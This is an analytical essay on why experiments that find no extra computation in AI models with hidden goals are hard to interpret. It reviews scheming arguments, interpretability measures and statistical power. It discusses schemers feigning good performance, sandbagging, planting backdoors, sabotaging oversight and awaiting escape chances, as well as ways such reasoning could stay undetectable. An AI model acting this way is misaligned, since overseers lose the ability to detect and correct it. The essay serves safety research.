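# Why finding no computational overhead for hidden goals is hard to interpret

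## Why a hidden goal is expected to cost computation

A hidden goal is an objective that influences an AI model's behaviour and that the model does not reveal to its developers or users. Some AI alignment researchers argue that such a goal takes extra computation to maintain, because the model has to do its task and also reason about how the task bears on the goal. The overhead of a hidden goal is the computation a model does because it has the goal, beyond what a matched model without the goal does. If this overhead exists, and if training tends to favour using less computation, then training should tend to select against hidden goals.

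A natural way to look for the overhead is to take two models with the same architecture, training data and abilities, only one of which has a hidden goal, and measure the internal computation each does on the same inputs. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have made this comparison. A null result, meaning no statistically significant difference, would not directly show that hidden goals require no extra computation or that the whole argument from computation fails, because several quite different situations would produce the same result.

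A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It predicts each token with a forward pass, which is one run through the network's layers. Every pass goes through the same layers, so a hidden goal cannot make a single pass longer. Any overhead would have to come from what the layers compute during a pass or from extra tokens the model writes.

The model with the hidden goal would probably be a model organism, meaning a model that researchers deliberately give a hidden goal or a similar property to study it. According to *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), every such model organism trades off how reliably it shows the behaviour of interest against how plausibly that behaviour would arise in an ordinary training pipeline.

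The speed prior links computation to selection. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the term for a probability distribution that gives less weight to data that take longer to compute. Alignment researchers use it more loosely for any tendency of training to favour solutions that use less computation, which is the sense used here.

### Where the extra reasoning would come from

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the most detailed account of the computational overhead, but it covers only schemers, a narrower class than models with hidden goals. Carlsmith defines a schemer as a model that understands its training process and performs well in it in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of reasoning that a schemer must or may do and that other models can skip.

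- **Deciding to perform well in training.** The schemer's aim lies beyond the current training episode, while training rewards only what happens within the episode. The model therefore has to reason backwards from the distant aim to the conclusion that good performance now will serve it. That reasoning draws on predictions about whether good performance will protect its goals from modification and whether a chance of power will come.
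- **Checking whether it is time to act.** The schemer has to judge, often enough and accurately enough, whether it could now escape human control and succeed. Developers may make this harder by staging false opportunities.
- **Undermining oversight early.** The schemer may insert backdoors into code, deliberately underperform, or sabotage alignment research while humans still control it. It then needs computation for the act and more for the cover story, which has to stay consistent under scrutiny.

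Of these sources of overhead, only early undermining is optional. A schemer can skip it and behave exactly as a model that simply seeks reward would, until an obvious opportunity arrives. Carlsmith compares this with espionage, where a spy can act like any loyal employee while merely feigning loyalty, but not while also sabotaging the project. A model that never undermines anything adds overhead only through the decision and the checks. On a batch of routine inputs, researchers would therefore be looking for the version of scheming that adds the least computation.

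These arguments rest on a general claim that deception takes more mental work than honesty. An innocent suspect can recall what he did on the night of the murder, while a guilty one has to invent an account and keep its details consistent. But the amount of extra work depends on who is being deceived, and Carlsmith grants that deception may be easy for an agent much more sophisticated than the people it deceives.

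Carlsmith is unsure how much extra computation scheming takes in absolute terms. In his experience, the people most worried about scheming tend to expect it to take little. They think the model will notice that performing well serves its goals, easily tell real opportunities from traps, and face supervision weak enough to get around. For models only somewhat better than humans, Carlsmith finds this plausible for deciding to perform well, less plausible for checking whether an opportunity is a trap, and least plausible for undermining supervision early on. A schemer under heavy monitoring resembles someone planning a coup in a surveillance state whose police keep setting traps. It has to check enough to avoid getting caught without taking so much capacity from the task that it scores worse in training.

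### Earlier arguments from running time

The idea predates Carlsmith's report. Around 2022, contributors to the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked websites where alignment researchers discuss their work, argued that planning to deceive takes at least one step more than planning to do the task. For example, an employee who wants to replace his boss has to think about how doing his job well will look, as well as about the job itself. *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary of an argument by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, includes the same premise that deceptive models are slower and use more computation than aligned ones. It adds that biasing models towards less computation is unlikely to work as a safety strategy, because the resulting models would perform too poorly to compete.

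Some of these writers set the comparison out as a sum of running times. In simplified form, with *t* for the time that each operation takes, the programs they compared were:

- an honest program: *t*(find the intended objective) + *t*(pursue it);
- a deceptive program that works everything out afresh: *t*(plan for the world outside training) + *t*(infer what training rewards) + *t*(combine the two) + *t*(pursue the rewarded objective);
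- a deceptive program that stores its knowledge of the intended objective: *t*(check whether it is still in training) + *t*(find the intended objective) + *t*(pursue it).

The honest program is the fastest, but the margin varies widely. The deceptive program that works everything out afresh does a good deal of extra planning and inference in every episode, while the one that stores its knowledge adds only the check. "Deception takes extra computation" could therefore mean an overhead anywhere between one quick check and a whole second line of planning. One objection in the same discussions was that a competent optimiser may already do most of the inference about its environment while pursuing any objective, which would reduce even the larger overhead.

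One version of the forum writers' argument counted computation as misbehaviour only if it contributes nothing to performance on the task. Under that definition, a misbehaving program must use more computation than an otherwise identical program that sits idle instead. This follows from the definition, but it leaves open the empirical question of whether the hidden goals that neural networks actually learn need such computation.

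The same version distinguished the average computation a program uses from the maximum. A program can scheme on easy inputs, where it has capacity to spare, without exceeding the computation it needs on hard ones. Its maximum then matches an honest program's, and only its average is higher. An experimenter who compared only the two models' maximum computation would miss the difference.

### The 0.1% estimate

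Carlsmith roughly estimates how large the overhead might be, using a kind of calculation he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The calculation measures the overhead in serial steps, which are operations that must each wait for the result of an earlier one.

1. Take a purely feedforward network, in which information passes through the layers once without looping back, and give it 1,000 layers.
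2. Assume that it can carry out fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input.
3. Assume that the reasoning behind the decision to perform well in training takes at least ten of those steps.
4. Assume that the model does not begin working towards reward until this reasoning is complete.
5. The decision then uses about 10 / 10,000 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of the computation that could have gone towards reward.

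This estimate isn't based on any measurement, and Carlsmith himself describes it as very initial and hazy. He assumes at most 10,000 steps in total and at least ten for the decision, so 0.1% is a lower bound for the decision under those assumptions. It excludes the checks and any early undermining.

The result depends heavily on the depth of the network. Ten thousand steps over 1,000 layers is ten steps per layer, so a ten-step decision takes up the equivalent of one layer, or 0.1% of the total. Carlsmith mentions a report that GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, has about 120 layers. At ten steps per layer, that makes 1,200 serial steps, and the same decision takes up about 0.8% of them. Nobody knows whether ten is the right number of steps for the decision, either.

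Carlsmith adds two caveats that could remove most of the estimated overhead. First, a model might do the reasoning in parallel with other serial processing that helps it earn reward, in which case the fourth assumption fails and the decision causes no delay. The decision would still use some of the network's width (the operations that each layer performs side by side), but the estimate leaves width out. It counts the length of a chain of steps and treats that as a share of total computation. Second, a model that can store the conclusion "perform well in training" need not derive it again on every forward pass, so the 0.1% overhead would arise only once or occasionally. Carlsmith is also unsure how the estimate applies to networks with more recurrent processing, which pass information through the same machinery repeatedly.

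He makes the estimate to compare it with the advantage a schemer might have from a simpler goal, and he acknowledges that other influences on training could outweigh differences this small.

### What has to be true for an overhead to appear

A measured difference between the two models requires all of the following.

1. The model actually does the extra reasoning when researchers test it.
2. It does the reasoning at the tokens they measure.
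3. At least part of the reasoning comes on top of the model's other work, without reusing or replacing it.
4. The amount is large enough for the measure to detect.

A difference could appear in a test model quite unlike the models people worry about. Whether or not we find a difference, we can apply the result to those models only if we also assume that the model with the hidden goal resembles them.

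The four listed conditions together imply a difference. If no difference appears, at least one of them is false, but the null result alone does not show which. This is an example of what philosophers of science call the Duhem–Quine problem, in which an experiment tests several hypotheses together and cannot test one in isolation.

A null result may change a researcher's beliefs only a little. Suppose, for illustration, that she gives each of the four conditions an 80% chance of being true, treats them as independent, and expects a difference if and only if all four hold. The chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so she should expect a null result about 59% of the time. If she gets one, her confidence in each condition falls only from 80% to about 66%. Suppose instead that she is 95% sure of each of the first three conditions but only 30% sure that her measure is sensitive enough.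 A null result then lowers her confidence in the measure to about 6%, and her confidence in each of the others to about 93%. Confidence falls most in the condition that was least certain beforehand, so in this second case she learns about her measure and almost nothing about hidden goals.

None of these assumptions is about what training favours. The claim that a hidden goal has an overhead is about what goes on inside a finished model, while the claim that training penalises overhead is about the process that produced the model. A speed prior concerns only this process. A goal's speed cost is the disadvantage it suffers under a speed prior because of its overhead, so a goal has no speed cost if it has no overhead or if training does not penalise overhead. Writers on deceptive alignment have often used "speed costs" for the extra reasoning itself, which makes the two claims easy to confuse.

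Carlsmith describes two ways the penalty might work. The extra reasoning could lower the model's reward by taking capacity from the task, or the training algorithm could have a built-in bias toward faster computation, whatever its effect on reward. Comparing two finished models doesn't directly measure either effect.

There are five possible explanations for a null result. The hidden goal may require extra computation, but too little to measure. The model may spread that computation across tokens or do it during training, so that little remains at any token the researchers examine. The goal may rely on machinery that the model already uses for other purposes, such as predicting what people want to hear, and add almost no computation. The test model may be unrepresentative, with a goal so simple or so artificially installed that it needs none of the reasoning a naturally arising schemer would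 need. Finally, speed priors may be weak, meaning that training puts little pressure on the model to save computation. In that case, the model without the goal may also waste computation, which can mask whatever the goal adds.

### The nearest published experiments

Existing experiments come close to this comparison but don't make it. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to pursue a hidden objective and a control model without one. It used the control to calibrate a monitor of the models' output, not to compare the two models' computation.

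The burden of a hidden goal showed up as a loss of accuracy in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave two models four-digit multiplication problems with a secret instruction to answer "N/A" whenever the true product had a certain arithmetical property, such as being odd. The models had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning, and in one condition meaningless filler tokens came before the answer. On the problems where the models gave a number, the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B was substantially lower than without the secret instruction, while the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did not change.

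Claude's unchanged score looks like a small null result, and it is open to the same doubts. Even with filler tokens and the easiest rule, Claude gave the required "N/A" in only 44.5% of the cases that called for it, so its score may have stayed the same partly because it often failed to carry out the hidden task. Qwen's drop doesn't establish that the goal used up computation either. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that Qwen learned a shortcut for the hidden rule and got worse at the multiplication as a result. Interference between the two tasks could cause this, as could a shortage of capacity. Both models also got the goal from a prompt, not from training.

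*Rift* (2026) reports that residual rank, an internal measure, was higher when a model told a lie of its own invention than when it answered truthfully about the same facts. It was higher still when the prompt also told the model to conceal the lie. This ordering would be expected if lying and concealment each took extra computation. However, the paper warns that the concealment prompt was longer, and that residual rank can rise with text length. *Rift* also compares one model when it is lying and when it is not, whereas a model with a hidden goal may process thousands of ordinary inputs without having to lie.

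## How computation is measured when every token gets the same amount

Counting arithmetic operations, the obvious way to compare the computation of two models, gives nearly identical results for models with the same architecture, whatever they are working on. A standard transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, uses every weight in every layer once for each token. Each use takes a multiplication and an addition, so a model with 32 billion weights does about 64 billion operations per token, whether the token is a comma or the answer to a hard sum. Attention, the mechanism through which a token draws on earlier ones, adds arithmetic that grows with the length of the text but does not depend on its content. Some models divide their layers into blocks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. The choice of experts changes which weights are used,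 but usually not how many.

A count of operations per token therefore cannot reveal a hidden goal's overhead, which could instead take any of these forms:

- depth used: how many layers the model needs before it has more or less reached its prediction;
- components used: how many parts of the network contribute to the result;
- capacity displaced: how much worse the model does its main task because the goal takes up room;
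- tokens generated: how much the model writes before it answers.

### Effective depth

Each layer of a transformer reads the residual stream, a running vector at each token position, and adds its own output to it. If *h*(*l*) is the residual stream as it enters layer *l*, and *u*(*l*) is what the layer adds, then

*h*(*l* + 1) = *h*(*l*) + *u*(*l*).

Layers only add to the stream, so researchers can separate one layer's contribution from everything before it. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) uses this property to study effective depth, an estimate of how many layers build new features before the rest mainly refine the prediction. The paper relies on three main measures.

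The cosine similarity between a layer's output and the residual stream compares the directions of the two vectors:

cos(*l*) = *u*(*l*) · *h*(*l*) / (‖*u*(*l*)‖ × ‖*h*(*l*)‖).

A value near zero suggests that the layer is writing something new, a negative value that it is erasing something, and a positive value that it is strengthening what is already there. Csordás and colleagues point out two weaknesses. Networks probably store many features in overlapping directions, which makes the value harder to interpret. And if a layer erases or strengthens one feature while writing another, the value does not reflect the new feature.

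The logit lens applies the network's final output step to the residual stream partway through, as though the remaining layers did nothing:

*p*(*l*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*h*(*l*))).

Here norm rescales the vector, *W* turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers then compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between *p*(*l*) and the model's final prediction, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. They also count how many of the five most likely tokens the two distributions share. The lens measures only progress towards the next token, so it may show no change if a model considers acting on its hidden goal, decides against it and predicts the same token as before.

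The third measure is the effect of skipping a layer. Researchers run the model once normally and once with layer *s* left out, so that the residual stream passes that point unchanged. With *u*′(*l*) for what a later layer *l* adds in the second run,

effect of *s* on *l* = ‖*u*(*l*) − *u*′(*l*)‖ / ‖*u*(*l*)‖.

Csordás and colleagues took the largest effect of skipping a layer across the whole text and several prompts, because a model might need some layers only rarely. A large effect means later layers depend on the skipped one, but not that the skipped layer did a lot of work. If two layers do the same job, skipping either one may change little.

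Most of the tests used ten problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. In Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, all three measures changed around the middle of the network. The cosine similarity went from negative to positive, and the logit lens output began to converge on the final prediction. Skipping a layer beyond that point had little effect on later layers and almost none on later tokens, but it changed the current prediction about as much as skipping an early layer did. The second half of the network therefore matters, but mostly for refining the prediction.

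Csordás and colleagues then tested whether harder problems shift the work to later layers. They calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance *e*(*l*):

depth score = Σ *l* × *e*(*l*) / Σ *e*(*l*).

They tested the score on competition mathematics problems at several levels of difficulty and on factual questions that need different numbers of reasoning steps, with 20 examples at each level. The score did not rise with difficulty in either case. They concluded that the models process everything "with a fixed circuit on a fixed computation budget".

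*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) reduced the cosine and logit-lens curves to single numbers that could be compared across models and tasks. It defined effective depth in three ways: the layer where the average cosine similarity turns from negative to positive, the layer where the KL divergence falls below half its maximum, and the layer where the overlap in the top five tokens first exceeds 0.3. The benchmarks ranged from HellaSwag, in which a model picks the sensible continuation of a short text, through GSM8K to AIME24, a set of problems from a demanding high-school mathematics contest. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 64-layer model from Alibaba, the effective depths were as follows.

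| Definition of effective depth | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity turns positive | 43 | 46 | 43 |
| KL divergence falls below half its maximum | 60 | 58 | 58 |
| Top-five overlap exceeds 0.3 | 61 | 60 | 60 |

The choice of definition changed the measured effective depth by up to 18 layers, while the choice of benchmark changed it by at most three, with no steady increase from easy benchmarks to hard ones. Hu and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their metrics, especially the two based on the logit lens, show "some instability". One of their smaller models, with 28 layers, had an effective depth by KL divergence of 20 on HellaSwag, 24 on AIME24 and 1 on GSM8K, and it is implausible that the model solves arithmetic problems in a single layer.

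These results make it hard to use effective depth to look for a hidden goal. A null result is strong evidence against an overhead only if an overhead would probably have produced a difference. Effective depth barely differs between choosing a plausible sentence ending and solving a contest problem, and adding a quick check on a hidden goal would change a task's difficulty far less than that. Suppose a researcher thinks an overhead is as likely to exist as not, and her measure would show a difference 10% of the time if it exists and 5% of the time by chance if it doesn't. A null result then lowers her confidence in the overhead from 50% to about 49%.

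The readings may be flat because the measures are too crude to detect a real change in depth, or because the models use the same depth for every token and handle harder problems by writing more. Hu and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning used no more of their depth than the models they came from, which suggests that their better reasoning comes from longer text. If so, an unchanged effective depth would be accurate, but a hidden goal could still add overhead elsewhere, such as in the number of tokens.

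### Measures that respond to difficulty

Some newer experiments did find changes inside the network as problems get harder. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, 2026) suggest that Hu and colleagues missed the effect because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged their measures over many tokens. In their own task, the model reads a short story that states a chain of family relations and stops just before the word for how two of the people are related. The model has to supply that word as a single token, so it cannot spread the reasoning over a written answer. The researchers make the task harder by lengthening the chain.

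In several larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning, the logit lens showed the right answer emerging several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such gap, but they were also bad at the task. Curth and colleagues also used causal patching, which copies the internal state at one layer and token from a run on the original story into a run on an altered one. If the original answer comes back, the copied state carried the information that determined the answer. Patching showed that models generally use more layers to combine information across tokens when the chain is longer.

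Curth and colleagues' results for fine-tuned models matter more for hidden goals, because most model organisms are fine-tuned. They trained models on the family task in two ways. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a small set of added weights and here left most of the network's internal structure unchanged. After full fine-tuning, the logit lens clearly showed that harder problems took more layers, but the models had lost their general ability to write text. After LoRA training, the lens showed almost no difference between easy and hard problems, while patching showed that the models used more of their depth on the hard ones. Researchers who had used only the lens on the LoRA models would have reported a null result, even though patching found a difference in the same models.

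Lu, Fan and Xu (2026), in *HyperLens*, also found the plain logit lens too coarse. For Qwen2.5-7B, it gave almost indistinguishable curves for easy and hard coding tasks. They passed each intermediate state through the last few layers of the network before reading off a prediction, and this separated the curves. Their measure of effort, Ω, adds up the model's remaining uncertainty over the layers that refine the prediction:

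Ω = Σ (1 − *C*(*l*)),

where *C*(*l*) is the average probability that the reading at layer *l* gives to its top tokens. On the coding tasks, Ω rose from 1.78 for easy problems to 3.05 for hard ones. But for each model Lu and colleagues reported the number of extra layers (one, three or five) that gave the largest gap between easy and hard tasks, which makes a gap easier to find. Ω would also rise if the right continuation were merely less predictable, even if the model did no extra work to find it.

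*Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) uses a different kind of internal measure, effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions over which a model's internal states spread out as it writes an answer. This measure separated the easiest problems in a standard mathematics set from the hardest very well, scoring 0.90 for a model with half a billion weights and 0.96 for one with seven billion, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The larger model succeeded in nearly half of its attempts at the hard problems, so the measure was not simply picking out problems the model could not solve. However, longer answers give the internal states more room to spread, so part of the separation could come from answer length.

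Any of these measures must at least respond to difficulty. Before trusting a null result about a hidden goal, a researcher would also need to check whether the measure detects an extra computation of known size.

### Settling depth and the deep-thinking ratio

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, apply the logit lens to each token separately. For token *t* and layer *l*, they compute

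*D*(*t*, *l*) = JSD(final distribution, distribution at layer *l*),

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common (using base-2 logarithms). The settling depth *c*(*t*) of the token is the first layer at which this difference reaches a threshold *g* or less:

*c*(*t*) = the smallest *l* for which *D*(*t*, *l*) ≤ *g*.

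The formula counts a distribution as settled from the first layer where it comes close to the final one, even if it later moves away and comes back. The distribution therefore may not stay close from that layer on, although the name suggests it does.

A token counts as a deep-thinking token if it settles only in the last part of the network, beyond a fraction *ρ* of the layers. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in a response of *T* tokens:

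deep-thinking ratio = (number of tokens with *c*(*t*) ≥ *ρL*) / *T*,

where *L* is the number of layers and *ρL* is rounded up. Chen and colleagues set *g* to 0.5 and *ρ* to 0.85. In a network of 36 layers, such as OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, a deep-thinking token is one that settles at layer 31 or later.

In one of their examples, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while the tokens after a plus or equals sign and the tokens of the final answer settled late. The answer "13" settled earlier when it appeared again, as expected if the model had already worked it out.

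They tested the ratio on eight model variants (some of them the same model at different reasoning settings) and four sets of hard mathematics and science questions, with 25 responses to each question. For each combination of model and question set, they sorted the responses into five groups by deep-thinking ratio and compared the groups' accuracy. Groups with a higher ratio tended to be more accurate, with an average correlation of 0.687. The correlation was positive in 30 of the 32 combinations, but in one of the exceptions it was −0.657. When they grouped the responses by length instead, longer responses tended to be less accurate, with an average correlation of −0.594. Each correlation uses only five group averages, and it would probably be much weaker for individual responses. The result also depends on the threshold *g*. In a check on one model, lowering it to 0.25 flattened the trend.

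These results link a higher ratio to correct answers, but they don't show that the ratio rises with the amount of computation a problem needs. If harder questions raised the ratio, and models got harder questions wrong more often, we would expect the ratio to correlate negatively with accuracy. The data fit at least as well with the explanation that wrong answers tend to be long and full of routine text that settles early. Before using the ratio to look for a hidden goal, a researcher would have to show that it rises when the model has something extra to work out.

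Settling depth still has an advantage over the averages that Csordás, Hu and their colleagues used, because it can be measured at each token. Most tokens in any text are routine, and an average over all of them hides what happens at the few that are not. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens and thinks about its hidden goal at ten of them, which makes those ten settle eight layers later. The average settling depth rises by only 0.08 of a layer. Hu and colleagues read a whole layer number off an averaged curve, so they would usually miss a shift this small. A token-by-token comparison could show that ten tokens had each settled eight layers later.

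The deep-thinking ratio avoids only part of this problem because it still averages over the response. If all ten tokens crossed into the last 15% of the layers, the ratio would rise by 0.01. To benefit fully from a token-level measure, a researcher has to compare individual tokens, which requires running both models on the same text and having some idea of where the goal might come up.

### Components used and capacity displaced

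Depth measures, like Carlsmith's count of serial steps, can miss work that a model does in parallel. If a layer processes the task and the hidden goal at the same time, the prediction need not settle any later than it would without the hidden goal.

Counting the components in a model's circuit for a task would capture some of this parallel work. A circuit is a set of components, such as attention heads or individual neurons, that together produce a particular behaviour. Interpretability researchers find one by disabling components one at a time and keeping those whose removal changes the behaviour. If the model with the hidden goal had a larger circuit for the same task than its matched partner, the extra components would be candidates for the overhead. Csordás and colleagues describe a related method for whole layers, in which they subtract one layer's output from the input to each later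 layer, without letting the change carry forward, and look for the layers that respond most. A strong response means that the later layer builds directly on the earlier one's result.

Circuit size can miss computation too. The count depends on how large an effect a component must have to be included. If two components can stand in for each other, disabling either one may change nothing, in which case the count leaves out both. The method also needs some behaviour to trace. On ordinary inputs, a model with a hidden goal may behave exactly like its partner, so its output can't be used to find the components that processed the goal without triggering any action.

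Displaced capacity can be measured without looking inside the network. Researchers give both models the same demanding task and compare their scores:

displaced capacity = score without the goal − score with the goal.

The measure covers every kind of competition for resources, whether the goal takes up layers, width or room in the residual stream. Baherwani and colleagues reported a difference of this kind in Qwen3, which multiplied less accurately when it also had a secret instruction.

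Csordás and colleagues found another possible case in small models trained from scratch on mathematics problems. Some models learned to predict both the questions and the answers, others only the answers. Questions are largely unpredictable, so learning to predict them is a heavy extra burden. The models trained only on answers used more of their layers to work out the answer, probably because they had more capacity free for it. On one set of calculations longer than those in training, a standard transformer trained only on answers got 48% right, compared with 41% for one trained on both. In a design that reuses the same weights in successive layers, the scores were 63% and 36%. All the models did well on problems like those in training, so a test limited to such problems would have shown little or no displacement.

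If a task leaves some of a model's capacity unused, the model can likewise use that capacity for a hidden goal without changing its score. A drop in the score is also hard to interpret, because further training can damage a model whether or not it instils a goal. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on ordinary grade-school mathematics, its accuracy on a different set of easy problems fell from 52% to 24%.

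### Counting reasoning tokens

Writing more tokens is the only form of overhead on the list that also raises the operation count. Each new token takes another forward pass, so a model that writes twice as much does roughly twice the arithmetic. Token counts are also easy to get. OpenAI, for example, withholds the text of its models' reasoning from customers but reports its length. But a token count doesn't measure anything that happens within a forward pass, and a hundred tokens of padding add as much to it as a hundred tokens of careful planning.

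The idea of using token counts to detect deception comes from research on people. In *Lying Takes Time*, a 2017 meta-analysis of reaction-time studies, Suchotzki and colleagues found that people generally take longer to respond when they lie than when they tell the truth. A liar has to hold back the truth as well as recall it, and may also have to watch his own behaviour and check whether the other person believes him. Psychologists call these demands on reasoning and short-term memory cognitive load.

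*Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (Morales, Dominik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same holds for language models, using the number of reasoning tokens in place of reaction time. Reasoning tokens are the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. An earlier study had found that models write more of them on problems that take people longer.

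The experiment tested Google's Gemma-4-e4b, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-9b. Each model answered 210 four-option multiple-choice questions. Some required applying a stated rule, some concerned facts or common opinion, and others concerned what a person should do. For every question, the model was instructed to play a truth-teller, a liar, or someone who doesn't care whether what he says is true. Morales and colleagues call this last character a bullshitter, after an essay by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. The final data contained between 11 and 20 complete rounds of the questions for each model.

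The models chose the right answer at least 99.9% of the time when instructed to tell the truth and a wrong one at least 96% of the time when instructed to lie. Morales and colleagues left out the exceptions. The token counts are geometric means.

| Model | Reasoning tokens for truth, compared with lying | Reasoning tokens for truth, compared with disregarding truth | Reasoning tokens for disregarding truth, compared with lying | Right answers when disregarding truth |
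|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 10.3% fewer | 9.4% fewer | no significant difference | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS | 50.9% fewer | 51.8% fewer | no significant difference | 76.1% |
| Qwen | 68.0% fewer | 75.3% fewer | 29.4% more | 41.2% |

GPT-OSS used about twice as many reasoning tokens when lying as when telling the truth, and Qwen used about three times as many. Gemma's figure understates the difference because it covers only the responses in which Gemma reasoned. Gemma skipped reasoning in 28.4% of cases when telling the truth and 5.8% when lying. The only exception was Gemma's answers to questions about facts and common opinion, where it did not use significantly more tokens when lying.

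When told to disregard the truth, two models used about as many tokens as when told to lie, and the third used more. Morales and colleagues had expected this instruction to need the fewest tokens, because a liar has to know the right answer to avoid it, but someone who doesn't care about the truth can pick any option. If lying took extra tokens because the models were holding back the truth, disregarding the truth should have taken few. GPT-OSS fits that explanation worst. When told to disregard the truth, it gave the right answer about three-quarters of the time, so it usually wasn't concealing anything, yet it still used about twice as many tokens as when told to be truthful.

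Other features that lying and disregarding the truth share could account for the extra computation. Both are unusual roles, and the models sometimes used tokens to work out what the role required and check that their answer fitted it. Both roles also go against the models' training to be honest, and Qwen's reasoning sometimes included speculation about whether the instruction was a safety test. A liar also has to choose among three acceptable answers, whereas a truth-teller has only one. Some of the models' reasoning ranked the wrong answers by how convincing they were, which is closer to what people usually mean by deception.

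Concealment could still account for part of the extra computation, because the instruction to disregard the truth was a poor control. Every question also included an instruction to think carefully, step by step, which conflicts with not caring about the answer, and some of GPT-OSS's reasoning dealt with that conflict. Gemma picked the right answer only 11.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, so it seems to have been avoiding the truth and may have done much the same computation as a model that was lying. This experiment therefore can't separate the computation used to hold back the truth from the computation used to play an odd role.

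Even if lying on instruction takes extra reasoning, a hidden goal that a model acquired in training may not. The models in this experiment had to read the instruction, interpret it and reconcile it with their usual behaviour on every question. Training could make the same behaviour automatic. Morales and colleagues acknowledge that a model fine-tuned to be untruthful might spend little effort on it, since lying would no longer go against its training. The instructed models also lied on every question, which a model with a hidden goal need not do. They had nothing to hide from the people who had told them to lie, and their written reasoning often discussed the lie openly.

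Evidence about uninstructed lies is limited and mixed. In a post hoc analysis, Taylor and Bergen (2026), cited by Morales and colleagues, found that four models reasoned at greater length when they misrepresented their own actions without being told to. A 2024 hackathon report by Bakkireddy and Bakkireddy found that GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model that writes no separate reasoning, produced fewer tokens when it was deceptive. A model trained to hide a goal could also learn to keep its reasoning short. Its token count would then show no overhead, even if it did extra work within each forward pass.

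## When the cost is too small to measure

A hidden goal could add computation to every forward pass and still produce a null result if the added amount is small compared with the ordinary variation in the measurements. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the true difference were zero. Unsurprising data are compatible with that assumption, but many other assumptions may fit them equally well, so a non-significant result does not show that there is no difference. According to Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, around half of scientific papers wrongly present non-significant results as showing no effect.

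A confidence interval shows which sizes of overhead are compatible with the data. Suppose researchers measure the settling depth of two models and find that the one with the hidden goal settles 0.2 of a layer later on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.9. This is a null result because the interval contains zero, but the interval also extends to 0.9, so the goal may well delay settling by most of a layer. The data are strong evidence against an overhead of two layers, but they hardly distinguish between zero and half a layer.

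The power of an experiment is the probability that it finds a significant difference when a difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, so, as *Replication of null results* points out, they will still get a null result 20% of the time when the effect is real. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that the experiment would find with the chosen power. In a comparison of computation, this is the smallest overhead the experiment could reliably detect, called the measurement floor. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, it equals 2.8 standard errors. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses this figure to state how large a change in a model's behaviour each of his tests could have missed. The standard error in the example above is about 0.36 of a layer, so the measurement floor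 is one layer.

Without such a figure, a null result is hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues reported "no significant difference" in effective depth between ordinary models and versions trained to write long chains of reasoning. But for one pair of 28-layer models, the cosine measure gave depths of 11 and 16 on grade-school mathematics and identical depths on the other two benchmarks. They reported one number per model and benchmark, without error bars, so readers cannot tell whether the five-layer gap is real.

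### How many prompts the comparison needs

If *σ* is the standard deviation of the measurements and each group contains *n* of them, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is *σ*√(2/*n*). Setting the difference to be detected, *δ*, equal to the required number of standard errors and solving for *n* gives

*n* per group = 2 (*z* for significance + *z* for power)² *σ*² / *δ*².

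The two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84, which add up to the 2.8 above, so *n* is about 15.7 *σ*²/*δ*². Because *δ* is squared, detecting an overhead a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many measurements.

Suppose, for illustration, that a 64-layer model's settling depth varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 3 layers. Carlsmith estimated that deciding to perform well in training takes about 0.1% of a 1,000-layer network's computation. If the overhead is the same share of any network's computation, it comes to 0.064 of a layer here, and detecting it takes about 34,500 prompts per group. If the overhead is instead always ten serial steps, it takes up one layer at Carlsmith's ten steps per layer, and about 140 prompts per group are enough.

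Suppose a researcher runs 140 prompts per model and detects no overhead. If she had thought a one-layer overhead and no overhead equally likely, she should now give the one-layer overhead about a 17% chance. But if she had thought an overhead of 0.064 of a layer and no overhead equally likely, she should still give the small overhead about a 50% chance, because her experiment had only a 5.4% chance of detecting it, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. The null result is therefore good evidence against only the larger overhead, and nobody has tested which version of the hypothesis is right.

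The assumption of a constant share is stranger. At ten serial steps per layer, 0.064 of a layer is less than one step, and no chain of reasoning can be that short. The figure makes more sense as an average, since a model that went through the ten steps on about one prompt in sixteen would add about 0.064 of a layer per prompt.

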